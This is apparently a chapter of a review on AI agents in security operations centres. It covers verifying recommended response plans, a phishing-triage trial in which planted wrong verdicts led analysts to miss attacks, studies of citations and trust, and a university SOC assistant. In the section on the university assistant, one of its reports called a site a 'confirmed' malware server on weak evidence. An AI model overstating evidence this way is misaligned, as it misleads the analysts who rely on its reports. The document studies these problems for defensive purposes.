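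People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 with the recommendation alone. Working without a recommendation also may not protect people completely, since its estimated effect was only 0.10 smaller than that of the recommendation alone.

The lower criterion, which Benk and Miller describe as a bias, isn't always harmful. Without AI, people were very reluctant to decide that a theme was present (a criterion of about 1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. In a SOC, requiring less evidence of an attack would cause more false escalations but fewer missed attacks, which may be a good trade.

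A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous. Most of a triage agent's recommendations are to dismiss, and an analyst who sees hundreds of them may start to require more evidence before calling anything an attack. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because it reports one overall criterion without separating the effects of "present" and "absent" recommendations. A SOC could check by mixing known attacks into the alerts analysts review and recording missed attacks and false escalations separately, before and after introducing the agent.

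## Checking a recommended response plan: SOCpilot

Once an analyst accepts that an alert is real, someone has to decide how to respond, and agents now recommend responses too. A wrong recommendation at this stage can do more damage than a false escalation, which mostly wastes time. If an agent suggests disconnecting a bank's payment server and the analyst agrees, customers can't pay until someone reconnects it.

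A correct verdict doesn't justify an action by itself. Before approving one, an analyst has to check that:

- the diagnosis is right
- the action fits the diagnosis
- the organisation's rules allow it, since disconnecting a server may need a manager's approval
- the steps are in the right order
- the disruption is worth it.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that requires most of this, based on the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack. Every 30 minutes, an agent has to list its actions and their targets, cite log records, weigh data security against keeping systems and the business running, and predict what would happen if nobody acted. It can recommend doing nothing if it explains why. An agent can earn up to 40 points for naming the right targets but only up to 20 for choosing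 the right actions. The format has no field for the rule that permits an action or for how to undo it. The paper reports no results yet.

### How SOCpilot checks a plan

The check on rules is the easiest of the five for software to do. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested this check on 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. A language model reads an incident's records and recommends a plan for an analyst to review, but can't carry out any of it. The model must choose from a catalogue of five actions, which are subject to four rules.

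| Action | Rules |
|---|---|
| Collect forensic evidence | None |
| Isolate a machine | Required if the logs show a reverse shell, which gives an outsider a command line on the machine. Needs approval. |
| Reset administrator passwords | None |
| Block an outside address | None |
| Restore a machine | Only after collecting forensic evidence. Needs approval. |

A conventional program, the verifier, then repairs the plan. It adds any required action that is missing, adds any step that should have come earlier, and removes actions that need approval if the incident record shows no approval. It also records which rule led to each repair. If a plan contains only "restore the machine", the verifier adds evidence collection before it and then removes the restoration, leaving the analyst a plan with only the evidence collection step.

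GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. For comparison, the researchers converted the tasks that analysts had recorded for each incident into the same five actions. In the table, recall is the share of the analysts' actions that the plans included, and precision is the share of the plans' actions that the analysts had also taken.

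| Model and prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Actions removed | Recall | Precision before repair | Precision after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no rules | 36% | 73 | 76% | 83% | 95% |
| Claude, with rules | 87% | 182 | 76% | 67% | 93% |
| GPT, no rules | 54% | 113 | 81% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT, with rules | 47% | 98 | 74% | 81% | 97% |

### Why the repairs did not lower recall

The verifier removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations), and recall stayed the same in all four groups. The design of the comparison seems to have guaranteed that recall would not change, so this result may not show that the verifier can tell good actions from bad ones.

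The analysts' plans contained no restorations, so removing restorations couldn't lower recall. The researchers had no approval logs for isolations, so they inferred approval from the analysts' recorded tasks. Those records include 191 isolations, apparently one per incident, which leaves nine incidents without one. In three of the four groups, the verifier removed exactly nine isolations, so it seems to have removed an isolation only where the analysts hadn't made one. Inferring approval from the analysts' tasks would also explain why their own plans never broke a rule.

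Removing an action can also hide a useful suggestion, such as restoring a machine, which is a normal last step in a response. The verifier has another setting that keeps such actions and leaves the decision to a person. Recall is the same with this setting, but precision returns to its pre-repair level because the extra actions stay in the plan. Barbieri and colleagues chose removal for their main results because it gives the clearest record of repairs. In a working SOC, marking the step "needs approval" is probably better, because the analyst can then ask for it.

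### Stating a rule and checking it

Adding the rules to the prompt slightly reduced the share of GPT's plans that broke a rule, from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude's share from 36% to 87%. Nearly all of Claude's increase came from restorations without approval, which rose from 32.5% to 86.5% of its plans.

Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. The added text mentions restoring machines, which may have led Claude to include that step in its plans. The answer format, a list of action names, may also have contributed because it had no apparent way to write "restore the machine once a manager approves". Three reruns gave very similar rates, but the experiment covers only one wording of the rules and two models.

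A rule in a prompt only changes how likely a model is to follow it, and a SOC can't be sure without a test that the change is for the better. The models in the Android audit also failed to follow many of their instructions about citing evidence. A verifier applies a rule the same way to every plan, whichever model wrote it. Rules in the prompt can still be useful if they improve first drafts, but the SOC should measure whether they do, and measure again whenever it changes models.

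A verifier enforces only the rules written for it, and this experiment tested only the two approval rules, because none of the incidents contained the reverse-shell pattern and no plan restored a machine before collecting evidence. A separate check with 18 trial rules triggered 17 of them, so the software can handle other kinds of rule. But the 800 plans don't show how often models put steps in the wrong order.

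### What compliance does not establish

A plan can follow every rule and still fail to stop an attack. In this experiment, even an empty plan would have passed, because no incident triggered the only rule that requires an action.

The models' plans left out 515 password resets that the analysts had made, about two-thirds of the total. The verifier couldn't flag these omissions because no rule required a reset. But an intruder who has an administrator's password can log in again if the plan doesn't include resetting it.

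Agreement with the analysts doesn't prove that a plan is good either. Their records are almost the same for every incident. All 200 include evidence collection and, by the same count as before, 191 include an isolation and a password reset. A fixed list of those three actions, applied without reading the incidents, would have matched everything the analysts did and added only 18 actions that they didn't take. Neither model did as well. The analysts may have been following a template, and Barbieri and colleagues describe the records as a reference for comparison, not proof of what worked.

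*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) uses a more demanding test, comparing recommendations with actions that had succeeded against an attack. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended 89% of those actions on average, and 76% of its recommendations matched one. These averages cover only 11 recommendations from three periods of five or six minutes. The scoring also treated isolating the domain controller, the server that handles logins, as equivalent to restarting it. Both may contain the attack, but a restart is usually over in minutes, while isolation could keep employees from logging in until someone reverses it.

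### Retrieving a specific fix

Retrieved documents can also help a model choose an action that fits the diagnosis. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a planner that takes identifiers such as machine names and vulnerability numbers from the logs and looks them up in outside sources.

Their example, which is an illustration rather than a measured result, is CVE-2021-44228, the catalogue number of a flaw in the logging software Log4j. A model whose training data ended in 2020 would know nothing about the flaw and might recommend only "isolate host". With the retrieved entry, it could recommend a fix for the flaw. Isolating the machine would contain the attack, but if someone reconnected it without fixing the flaw, the attacker could get in the same way again.

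Retrieval helped the planner modestly in tests. The researchers ran it on 25 incidents from public datasets and counted the steps to full recovery, counting unnecessary steps twice. With retrieval, the planner averaged 13.5 steps and 3.0% of recoveries failed. Without it, the average was 14.7 steps and 4.1% failed. Removing the model's special training on incidents raised the average to 25.7 steps. Many of the test attacks were years old, so the model's training data may already have covered them. Retrieval would probably help more with newly disclosed flaws.

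The planner also proposes three candidate actions at each step, simulates the recovery that would follow each one, and picks the one with the shortest recovery. As with Sauron, the same model proposes and checks the actions, so it may repeat its own mistakes. Hammar and colleagues advise that a person validate most actions before anyone carries them out.

Choosing the fastest recovery could also favour skipping slow but important steps. In the published conference version, Hammar and colleagues (2026) give an example in which containing and assessing an attack takes one minute, preserving evidence two hours, removing the attacker and securing the system 25 minutes, and restoring service five. Preserving evidence accounts for almost 80% of the total. Their planner requires every recovery to complete this stage, so the model can't save time by skipping it unless the model wrongly predicts that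 it is already complete.

### Checking whether an attack path exists

A diagnosis can also be wrong because it describes something that couldn't have happened on this network. In *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), a language model proposes several explanations for an alert. A conventional program then compares each one with a map of which machines can connect to each other and what each account may do.

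In their one test case, a finance employee's account requested access to a finance database server that it had never used before.

| Explanation | Model's confidence | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using stolen credentials to move to the server | 0.74 | Possible. A network path exists and the account's group allows the connection. |
| Someone is abusing login tickets to gain more privileges | 0.52 | Possible if certain administrator credentials are on the server |
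| A harmless configuration error | 0.21 | Rejected. No service or scheduled task belongs to this user. |

In their discussion, Roy and Singh say the program rejected the third explanation because the path it required did not exist. That is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists a different reason and shows a confirmed path between the two machines for the first explanation.

The rejected explanation was also the harmless one, which makes rejecting it risky. The lack of a network path is a strong reason to rule out an attack that needs one, provided the map is complete. But the lack of a scheduled task rules out only one innocent cause. The employee might instead have started a new project that morning and opened the database for the first time.

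AgentSOC then scores possible actions with the formula 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact. Isolating the employee's workstation scored 0.599 (containment 0.92, impact 0.15), disabling the account 0.498, and monitoring alone 0.105. The ranking depends on rough estimates of containment and impact, so an analyst needs to see both as well as the score. If the workstation were needed to run payroll that day, for example, and isolating it had an impact above about 0.49, disabling the account would rank first. Isolating the workstation also doesn't fully fit the diagnosis, since someone with stolen credentials could use them from another machine.

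The test is far too small to show that such checks work in practice. It used 5,000 login events and an artificial network of 50 nodes, and the system carried out none of its actions.

### What each step of a plan should show

Suppose the investigation of the finance laptop found the login from a new country and an unknown program that started certutil and is still running. The invented plan below shows the support for each step, with identifiers from the evidence ledger.

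| Step | Finding | Rule | Expected effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disconnect the laptop from the network, but leave it on | An unknown program started certutil and is still running (e:d20a96) | Analysts may disconnect employee laptops | The program can't send files out. The employee can't work on this laptop. | Reconnect it, which takes about a minute |
| 2. End the account's sessions and reset its password | The account logged in from a new country at 01:52 (e:3fa4c1) | Analysts may reset a password if they phone the employee | The old password stops working for everyone, including the employee | Give the employee a new password by phone |
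| 3. Copy the laptop's memory and disk | The program is still running (e:d20a96) | Required before any wipe | Preserves the evidence. Takes about two hours. | Nothing to undo |
| 4. Wipe the laptop and reinstall Windows | The program is still running (e:d20a96) | Needs the IT manager's approval, **not yet given** | Removes the program and everything else on the disk | Impossible, though step 3 keeps a copy of the files |

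The password reset comes before the copying because an intruder could otherwise use the account elsewhere for two more hours. Step 2 and disconnecting the laptop rest on different findings, so if the employee turns out to have been travelling, the analyst can drop step 2 and still disconnect the laptop. Because each step has its own rule, the first three can go ahead while the fourth waits for approval.

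A program can check the identifiers, the rules and the order, but the expected effect is a prediction. One way to test that prediction is to try the action on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. The system in Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) holds back an action and seeks this kind of feedback when its predictions are inconsistent. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) reports a recovery rate of around 90% across three test attacks for a planner that checks its commands this way. A twin can reveal disruption only if it includes the affected systems, which may be difficult for something like a monthly payroll run.

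*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that attaches a reversal script to the analyst's ticket for every action it proposes. The agent may carry out reversible actions, such as ending a session, on its own, but it needs a person's approval for any others. No script can reverse a wipe, so the analyst should confirm that the copy from step 3 is complete and readable before approving step 4.

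## Whether analysts catch a wrong verdict: the phishing triage trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports one of the few direct tests of whether analysts notice when an agent misclassifies a suspected attack. Bono works for Microsoft and tested one of its products, the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent. Employees report emails they suspect are phishing, which means attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The agent classifies each reported email as malicious or non-malicious and writes a short justification.

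### How the trial worked

The test used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 to be malicious and 82 harmless. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each triaged a queue of 25 emails.

For every email, an analyst could open a folder with a screenshot, the source text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and any attachments in a safe form. The analyst then had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't go back. Analysts who made a good-faith effort earned $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. They got four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless one.

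Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The ordering-only group (59 people) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
- The full-information group (56 people) saw the same order, the agent's verdict on screen, and its justification in a text file in the folder. They also learned that malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and non-malicious ones about 95%.

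The control and ordering-only groups differed only in the order of their emails, so comparing them isolates the effect of ordering. The ordering-only and full-information groups saw their emails in the same order, so any difference between them comes from what the agent told the analysts. The trial can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, because no group saw verdicts alone. Bono also doesn't report how many people opened the text file.

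### The headline results

In Bono's best-known result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as the control group. A true positive is a malicious email that the analyst called malicious.

The 6.5 is an estimate, because all the analysts in the trial worked through the full queue. In normal use, the product closes every email it judges harmless, and people review only the rest. Bono estimated the results of this arrangement from the full-information group's speed and accuracy on the emails the agent had flagged, then compared them with the control group's results on the full queue.

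Most of the gain comes from the shorter queue. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so a control analyst would see roughly one malicious email in every eight. If the agent makes no mistakes, every email it passes on is malicious, so the proportion of malicious emails is 8.5 times as high. The gain per minute was smaller, partly because analysts spent longer on each malicious email with the agent's help.

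To separate the sources of the gain, Bono applied the same shorter queue to the ordering-only group. The table shows the results under four sets of assumptions. The last column gives the share of the gain that came from shortening the queue, and the rest came from the verdicts and justifications.

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | True positives per minute, compared with control | Share of gain from the shorter queue |
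|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Bono's other headline result is a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The control group's F1 score averaged 0.53, with a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.79. With the agent and the shorter queue, the score was 0.93.

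This comparison also assumes a perfect agent. If every email in the queue is malicious, an analyst can't raise a false alarm, so precision is always 100%. Someone who clicked "malicious" 25 times without reading would get a perfect F1 score. The analysts did worse than the agent would have done alone, because they rejected 12% of its correct verdicts.

The agent got all 93 emails right, but only 11 were malicious, so an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails would still find all 11 about 9% of the time. According to Bono, Microsoft's measurements on much larger samples were close to 80% for both precision and recall, so the rows of the table that assume 80% are more realistic. With an 80% agent, the F1 score was 0.77, 48% higher than the control group's. Recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

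### The planted errors

Analysts can't catch mistakes if the agent makes none, so Bono planted some. To make a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious", and attached a justification the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the justification for a real one. He checked that nothing in the borrowed text obviously conflicted with the email. He made false positives in a similar way, by giving harmless emails a malicious verdict.

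This produced ten false negatives and five false positives, and each queue contained one of each. In each queue, the agent therefore appeared to flag five emails (four correctly) and clear 20 (19 correctly). These proportions match the accuracy figures the full-information group had received.

The table shows how often analysts made the wrong decision on each kind of email. The control group saw no verdicts, so its error rates show how hard the emails were without help.

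| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions, full information | Wrong decisions, control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% | No |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | No |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% | Yes |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict (about 26 of 56) missed the email too, compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). Since 83% caught the email without the agent and only 54% caught it with the agent, roughly a third of the analysts who would have caught it on their own missed it after seeing the verdict. This fits the definition of over-reliance.

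Antipov (2026) says in the Russian trade article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that a "safe" verdict triples the number of missed attacks. If that figure refers to this trial, it is a fair rounding of 2.7. But each person saw only one planted email of this kind, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 13 to 46 percentage points.

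The control group missed 17% of the planted emails and 18% of the other malicious ones, so the planted emails were not unusually hard. The full-information group missed 12% of malicious emails when the agent called them malicious and 46% when it called them harmless, although Bono drew both kinds from the same 11 emails.

Some of the increase may come from the order of the queue. The full-information group saw the five flagged emails first, then the planted email somewhere among 19 harmless ones, while the control group could see it anywhere in the queue. Someone who has just read a dozen harmless emails may stop looking carefully. The ordering-only group had the same queue without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much of the increase comes from ordering, but Bono doesn't report it.

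Agreeing with the agent was also partly reasonable. The analysts knew that a "not malicious" verdict had a 5% chance of being wrong. With four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, calling an email malicious improves the expected score only if it has more than a 20% chance of being malicious. An analyst who starts from 5% needs fairly strong evidence in the email to call it malicious. With the 2% threshold from the earlier triage example, the same analyst should escalate unless the email contains good evidence that it is harmless.

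### Why a "malicious" verdict gets more scrutiny

Bono concludes that analysts do not "rubber stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts. The data, though limited, support this. People with the agent's help were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept either its correct or its incorrect malicious verdicts, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

Each person saw only one planted false positive, though, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 6-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +25 points. More than half of the full-information group also agreed with the wrong malicious verdict, but people who had never seen the verdict reached the same conclusion about as often.

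The paper's abstract mentions the result for malicious verdicts but not the 46% miss rate for non-malicious ones, which matters more for triage.

The justifications may partly explain why analysts treated the two verdicts differently. In Bono's example of a malicious verdict, the agent writes that the email is a fake DocuSign notification and that its link leads to a domain that isn't legitimate. An analyst can check this by looking at the link. The justification for a non-malicious verdict mostly lists what the agent didn't find, such as "no suspicious requests or attachments were present in the email". To check that, the analyst has to read the whole email and decide what would count as suspicious, the same work as triaging it without help.

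The example also shows how an agent can mention a warning sign in its justification and then dismiss it. The agent notes that the sender has never written before and that the domain's reputation is unknown, then concludes that neither matters because everything else looks legitimate. These two facts are the best places to start a check, but the agent puts them in the third sentence of a paragraph arguing for closing the email. On a triage card, they would go under "evidence against".

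Bono removed obvious conflicts between the justifications borrowed from other emails and the emails they were attached to. This probably made the mistakes harder to catch, since a real mistake might include a detail that the email contradicts. But the borrowed text was also generic, which probably made the mistakes easier to catch. An agent that has misread an email could write something specific and more persuasive about it.

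### Whether people should review what the agent clears

Bono uses the planted errors to argue for closing emails that the agent judges harmless. He reasons that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway, so reviewing them takes time and adds little protection.

The trial's own figures allow a rough estimate of what closing them would cost. Suppose employees report 100 emails, 20 of them malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It flags 20 emails and clears 80, of which four are malicious. The table applies the trial's error rates and average times to those 80 emails. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but the totals add up only if they are minutes.)

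| What happens to the 80 cleared emails | Malicious emails caught, out of 4 | False alarms | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts review them and see the verdicts | 2.2 | 11 | 2.5 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdicts | 3.3 | 27 | 3.2 hours |

When analysts review the emails with the verdicts visible, they spend a little over an hour and raise about five false alarms for each malicious email they catch. That is a lot of work to stop a common scam, but little compared with the harm from an email that would have given an intruder access to the payroll system. Bono's conclusion is therefore right for some organisations and wrong for others. Whether it is right also depends on the agent, because a review has no missed emails to find when the agent catches them all, as it did with the 93 original emails.

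When the verdicts are hidden, analysts catch more malicious emails and spend slightly less time per malicious email, but they raise many more false alarms. The estimate probably overstates how well this works, because one in five emails in the control group's queue was malicious. People would probably miss a larger share of the malicious emails if only one in 20 were malicious.

If analysts review only a random sample of the cleared emails, they should review them without seeing the verdict. Otherwise, their agreement with the verdict is weak evidence that it was right.

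### Whether citations make people check

The justifications in Bono's trial had no citations. Adding a link to each claim would make checking easier, but only for people who open the links.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect ordinary users' trust in a chatbot's answers. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their choice. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

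The chatbot hadn't used the cited pages. For some participants, the researchers searched Google for each answer and cited the top results. For others, they cited pages that had come up for someone else's questions, so the citations were effectively random.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

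Ding and colleagues' estimates imply that random citations increased trust by only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. That increase could easily be due to chance, although they conclude that even random citations increase trust. The effect of relevant citations is better supported but small, at 0.39 points.

The results on checking citations are more relevant to a SOC. Of 1,976 answers with citations, participants checked the citations for 193, or just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation counted as a check. This takes about a second and shows only the page's address, so participants probably read a source for even fewer answers.

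People who checked citations tended to trust the answer less, but the study can't show whether they checked because they were already doubtful or became doubtful because of what they saw. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant source therefore seems to cancel the added trust from having a citation, but it didn't reduce people's trust in the chatbot's next few answers.

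The participants weren't analysts, and they had little reason to check answers to their own casual questions. Many of the answers were presumably right, so trusting them was usually not a mistake. An analyst who is responsible for the verdict should check more often. Still, a SOC shouldn't assume that providing citations is enough to protect anyone. It can see whether its analysts do check more often by logging how often they open the records behind a verdict before accepting it.

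### What analysts think of less accurate tools

Security analysts may also be willing to accept a tool's mistakes if its explanations are good. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about AI explanations. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept outputs, even less accurate ones, if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

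This is only weak, indirect evidence that mistakes are harder to spot when an output looks well supported. Rastogi and colleagues asked people for their views and showed them sample dashboards and explanations, but didn't give them wrong outputs to see whether they accepted them. The clearest support in the interviews comes from one analyst, who thought that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and who expected to learn from experience when the tool was wrong.

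Analysts seldom recheck dismissed alerts, so with experience they will discover many of the tool's false alarms but hardly any of its misses. They could therefore come to trust its "benign" verdicts more than they should.

The interviews are more useful for showing how analysts read explanations. One analyst said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations", and wanted clear next steps instead. Others skipped detailed scores and charts and went straight to the main finding and recommended action. One wanted to know where a confidence percentage came from before trusting it. If analysts read only the top of a report, evidence against the verdict has to appear there too.

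Rastogi and colleagues also describe a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. With the adapted explanations, average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's stated confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many mistakes they made. Matching the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate.

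### The Dropzone study

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports results much more favourable to AI assistance. The Alliance, a non-profit, randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to use either Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation agent, or standard Amazon and Microsoft security tools. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and the other about failed logins to a Microsoft account service.

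Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that people with the agent were 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert. They also decided correctly more often whether the alert needed further action. Accuracy was 97% with the agent and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. The Alliance describes this as "22–29%" more accurate, which is the difference in percentage points.

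Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the accuracy without the agent as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's own figures are probably correct, because they match its headline.

Dropzone AI supported the project. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the report as the work of both organisations, but said that Dropzone, a corporate member, had no influence on its content and that the Alliance's own staff analysed the data. The announcement doesn't state how much money was involved. Dropzone's website calls the study independent, which is too strong a description for a study of its own product that it helped to support.

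A bigger problem is that neither the Alliance's announcement nor Dropzone's article mentions any mistake by the agent. Both alerts had already passed initial triage, and the report, as Virtualization Review quotes it, covers cases in which people must "validate a malicious finding". If the agent was right about both alerts, agreeing with it was enough to get the right answer. The study is decent evidence that a correct agent helps people work faster and more accurately, but it can't show what happens when the agent is wrong.

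Both groups were equally confident in their findings (3.6 to 3.7 out of 4), even though the group without the agent was right much less often, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here. Virtualization Review also argues that this equal confidence shows the results don't reflect over-reliance, but people who accept a wrong verdict can feel just as confident as people who investigated it properly.

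In Bono's trial, analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss a malicious email once the agent had cleared it, a problem that is easy to miss in a study without wrong verdicts. Without the planted errors, accuracy would have been about 86% with full information and 68% in the control group. Including them lowers the first figure only to about 83%, because they make up two emails in 25. A buyer who saw only overall accuracy would conclude that the agent was a clear improvement and would not know about the missed emails.

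### Planting errors in a SOC's own queue

A SOC can run a version of Bono's test on any agent it uses. It would take old alerts about confirmed attacks, change the agent's verdict to "benign", and attach a justification that fits the alert. It would then mix these alerts into the queue and count how many the analysts dismiss. Some analysts would need to see the same alerts without a verdict, because a high miss rate might otherwise only mean that the alerts were hard.

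Planted errors should be rare. If a third of the agent's verdicts are suddenly wrong, analysts will notice and become more careful than usual. Bono's rate of one false "not malicious" verdict in 20 is a sensible starting point, but a SOC that knows its agent's real error rate should use that rate instead. Analysts should know that such tests take place, even if they don't know when. Someone also has to make sure nobody disconnects a real machine because of a planted alert.

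The number of planted alerts needed depends on the size of the effect the trial is meant to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, detecting a difference as large as Bono's (17% versus 46%) takes about 36 decisions with the verdict and 36 without it. A team of ten could do this with seven or eight planted alerts each. Detecting an increase from 17% to 27% would take about 265 decisions of each kind, which is realistic only for a large SOC or over many months. The numbers would be somewhat higher in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

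The same method can compare two displays by giving half the planted alerts a plain justification and the other half one that links to the log records and lists what the agent didn't check. The extra detail is worth the reading time if it helps analysts catch more of the mistakes. If analysts report more trust in the longer display without catching more mistakes, the SOC has made wrong verdicts more convincing.

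## An AI assistant used for four months in a university SOC

Planted errors test whether analysts catch a mistake. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead studied whether analysts would choose to use an agent in their daily work and what they would do with its reports. The study took place in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts are students. Two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts for about 14 months. They built an AI assistant around their own tasks and opened it to experienced colleagues for the last four months.

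### How the assistant investigates and reports

As analysts, the researchers spent much of their time copying values from one browser tab to another. An alert might report that a machine had contacted a suspicious website but give only a network address. The analyst then had to do a series of lookups, each depending on the one before: look the site up in a threat intelligence service, search the SIEM for the internal machine, find its name in a record of which device had which address, and identify its owner.

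*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, shows an early version of the assistant handling a real alert about a possible backdoor. The assistant looked up the website on VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the site's name and none flagged its network address. The assistant's report called the site a "confirmed" control server for the malware, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A reader who saw the VirusTotal page would notice that 78 products had not flagged the site.

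The version that colleagues used could only read data. It couldn't close a ticket, disable an account or change anything else, so a bad investigation wasted time but did no other damage. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model running on a computer inside the SOC, which kept sensitive records inside the organisation.

The assistant's draft followed the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, recommendations and supporting evidence. The interface showed and saved every query and its raw result, so an analyst could trace a claim to its source.

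Analysts could rewrite the assistant's standing instructions (the system prompt) without help from the researchers. It specified the order of the searches, when to drop a lead, and how to lay out the report. Analysts kept several named versions and switched between them.

### Screenshots as evidence

At first the assistant reported each lookup as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. On 28 May 2026, the researchers added a feature that opened the web page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft.

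Analysts used the assistant for almost none of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks. In the last four weeks of the 15-week record, they used it for 47.9% of tickets, with a peak of 65.4% in the final week. The researchers examined 105 tickets from after the change. Analysts kept all the screenshots in 78 of these tickets and some in 17.

A screenshot lets a person see at a glance that the evidence exists. The model could only write text, so it could have made up a VirusTotal result in a sentence but not in a screenshot. The screenshot doesn't show that the assistant looked up the right thing or that its conclusion follows from the result.

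Screenshots can also help analysts spot a bad search. One analyst told the assistant that its screenshot showed no results because the query had covered only one kind of log. The analyst could not have seen this if the assistant had reported only "no results."

### What the reuse score measures

The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts filed for 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July. Six analysts handled these tickets, but three of them handled 100. The analysts used all of the draft's text in 35 tickets, part of it in 63, and none of it in ten. The claim that analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of cases comes from these counts.

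Banstola and colleagues also calculated a reuse score for each ticket, which measures how similar the words of the two texts are, regardless of their order. The median was 96.7%. Reports that analysts wrote independently still had a median of 51.3%, because two reports on the same incident share addresses, machine names and technical terms. A score of about 50% therefore probably means the analyst wrote the report from scratch.

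High scores can mislead too. The standard formula gives 100% whenever every word in one text also appears in the other, so the score stays at 100% if an analyst only deletes a paragraph of doubts. Changing "malicious" to "benign" in a long report barely lowers it. The score therefore measures how much of the wording analysts replaced, not how much of the analysis they accepted.

It also depends heavily on layout. On 17 July, the researchers added a revised set of default instructions that changed only the report's layout. The original set stayed available, and many analysts used their own instructions.

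| Instructions | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

The revised default used the same tools and search order as the original, but its median reuse was 24 points higher. The tickets and analysts differed between the groups, so layout may not explain the whole gap. Still, analysts seem much more willing to file a report that already looks the way they want.

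Letting analysts direct the assistant also carries a risk. During one investigation, an analyst told it that every address under the university's own domain was "not malicious". Following that rule would prevent many false alarms, but the assistant would also clear any university server that an intruder had taken over. If an analyst saved such a rule in their instructions, it would affect every later ticket, much like an exclusion in a detection rule.

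### Which verdicts analysts changed

The assistant's draft verdict matched the analyst's final one in 72 of the 108 tickets. The table shows all the combinations.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

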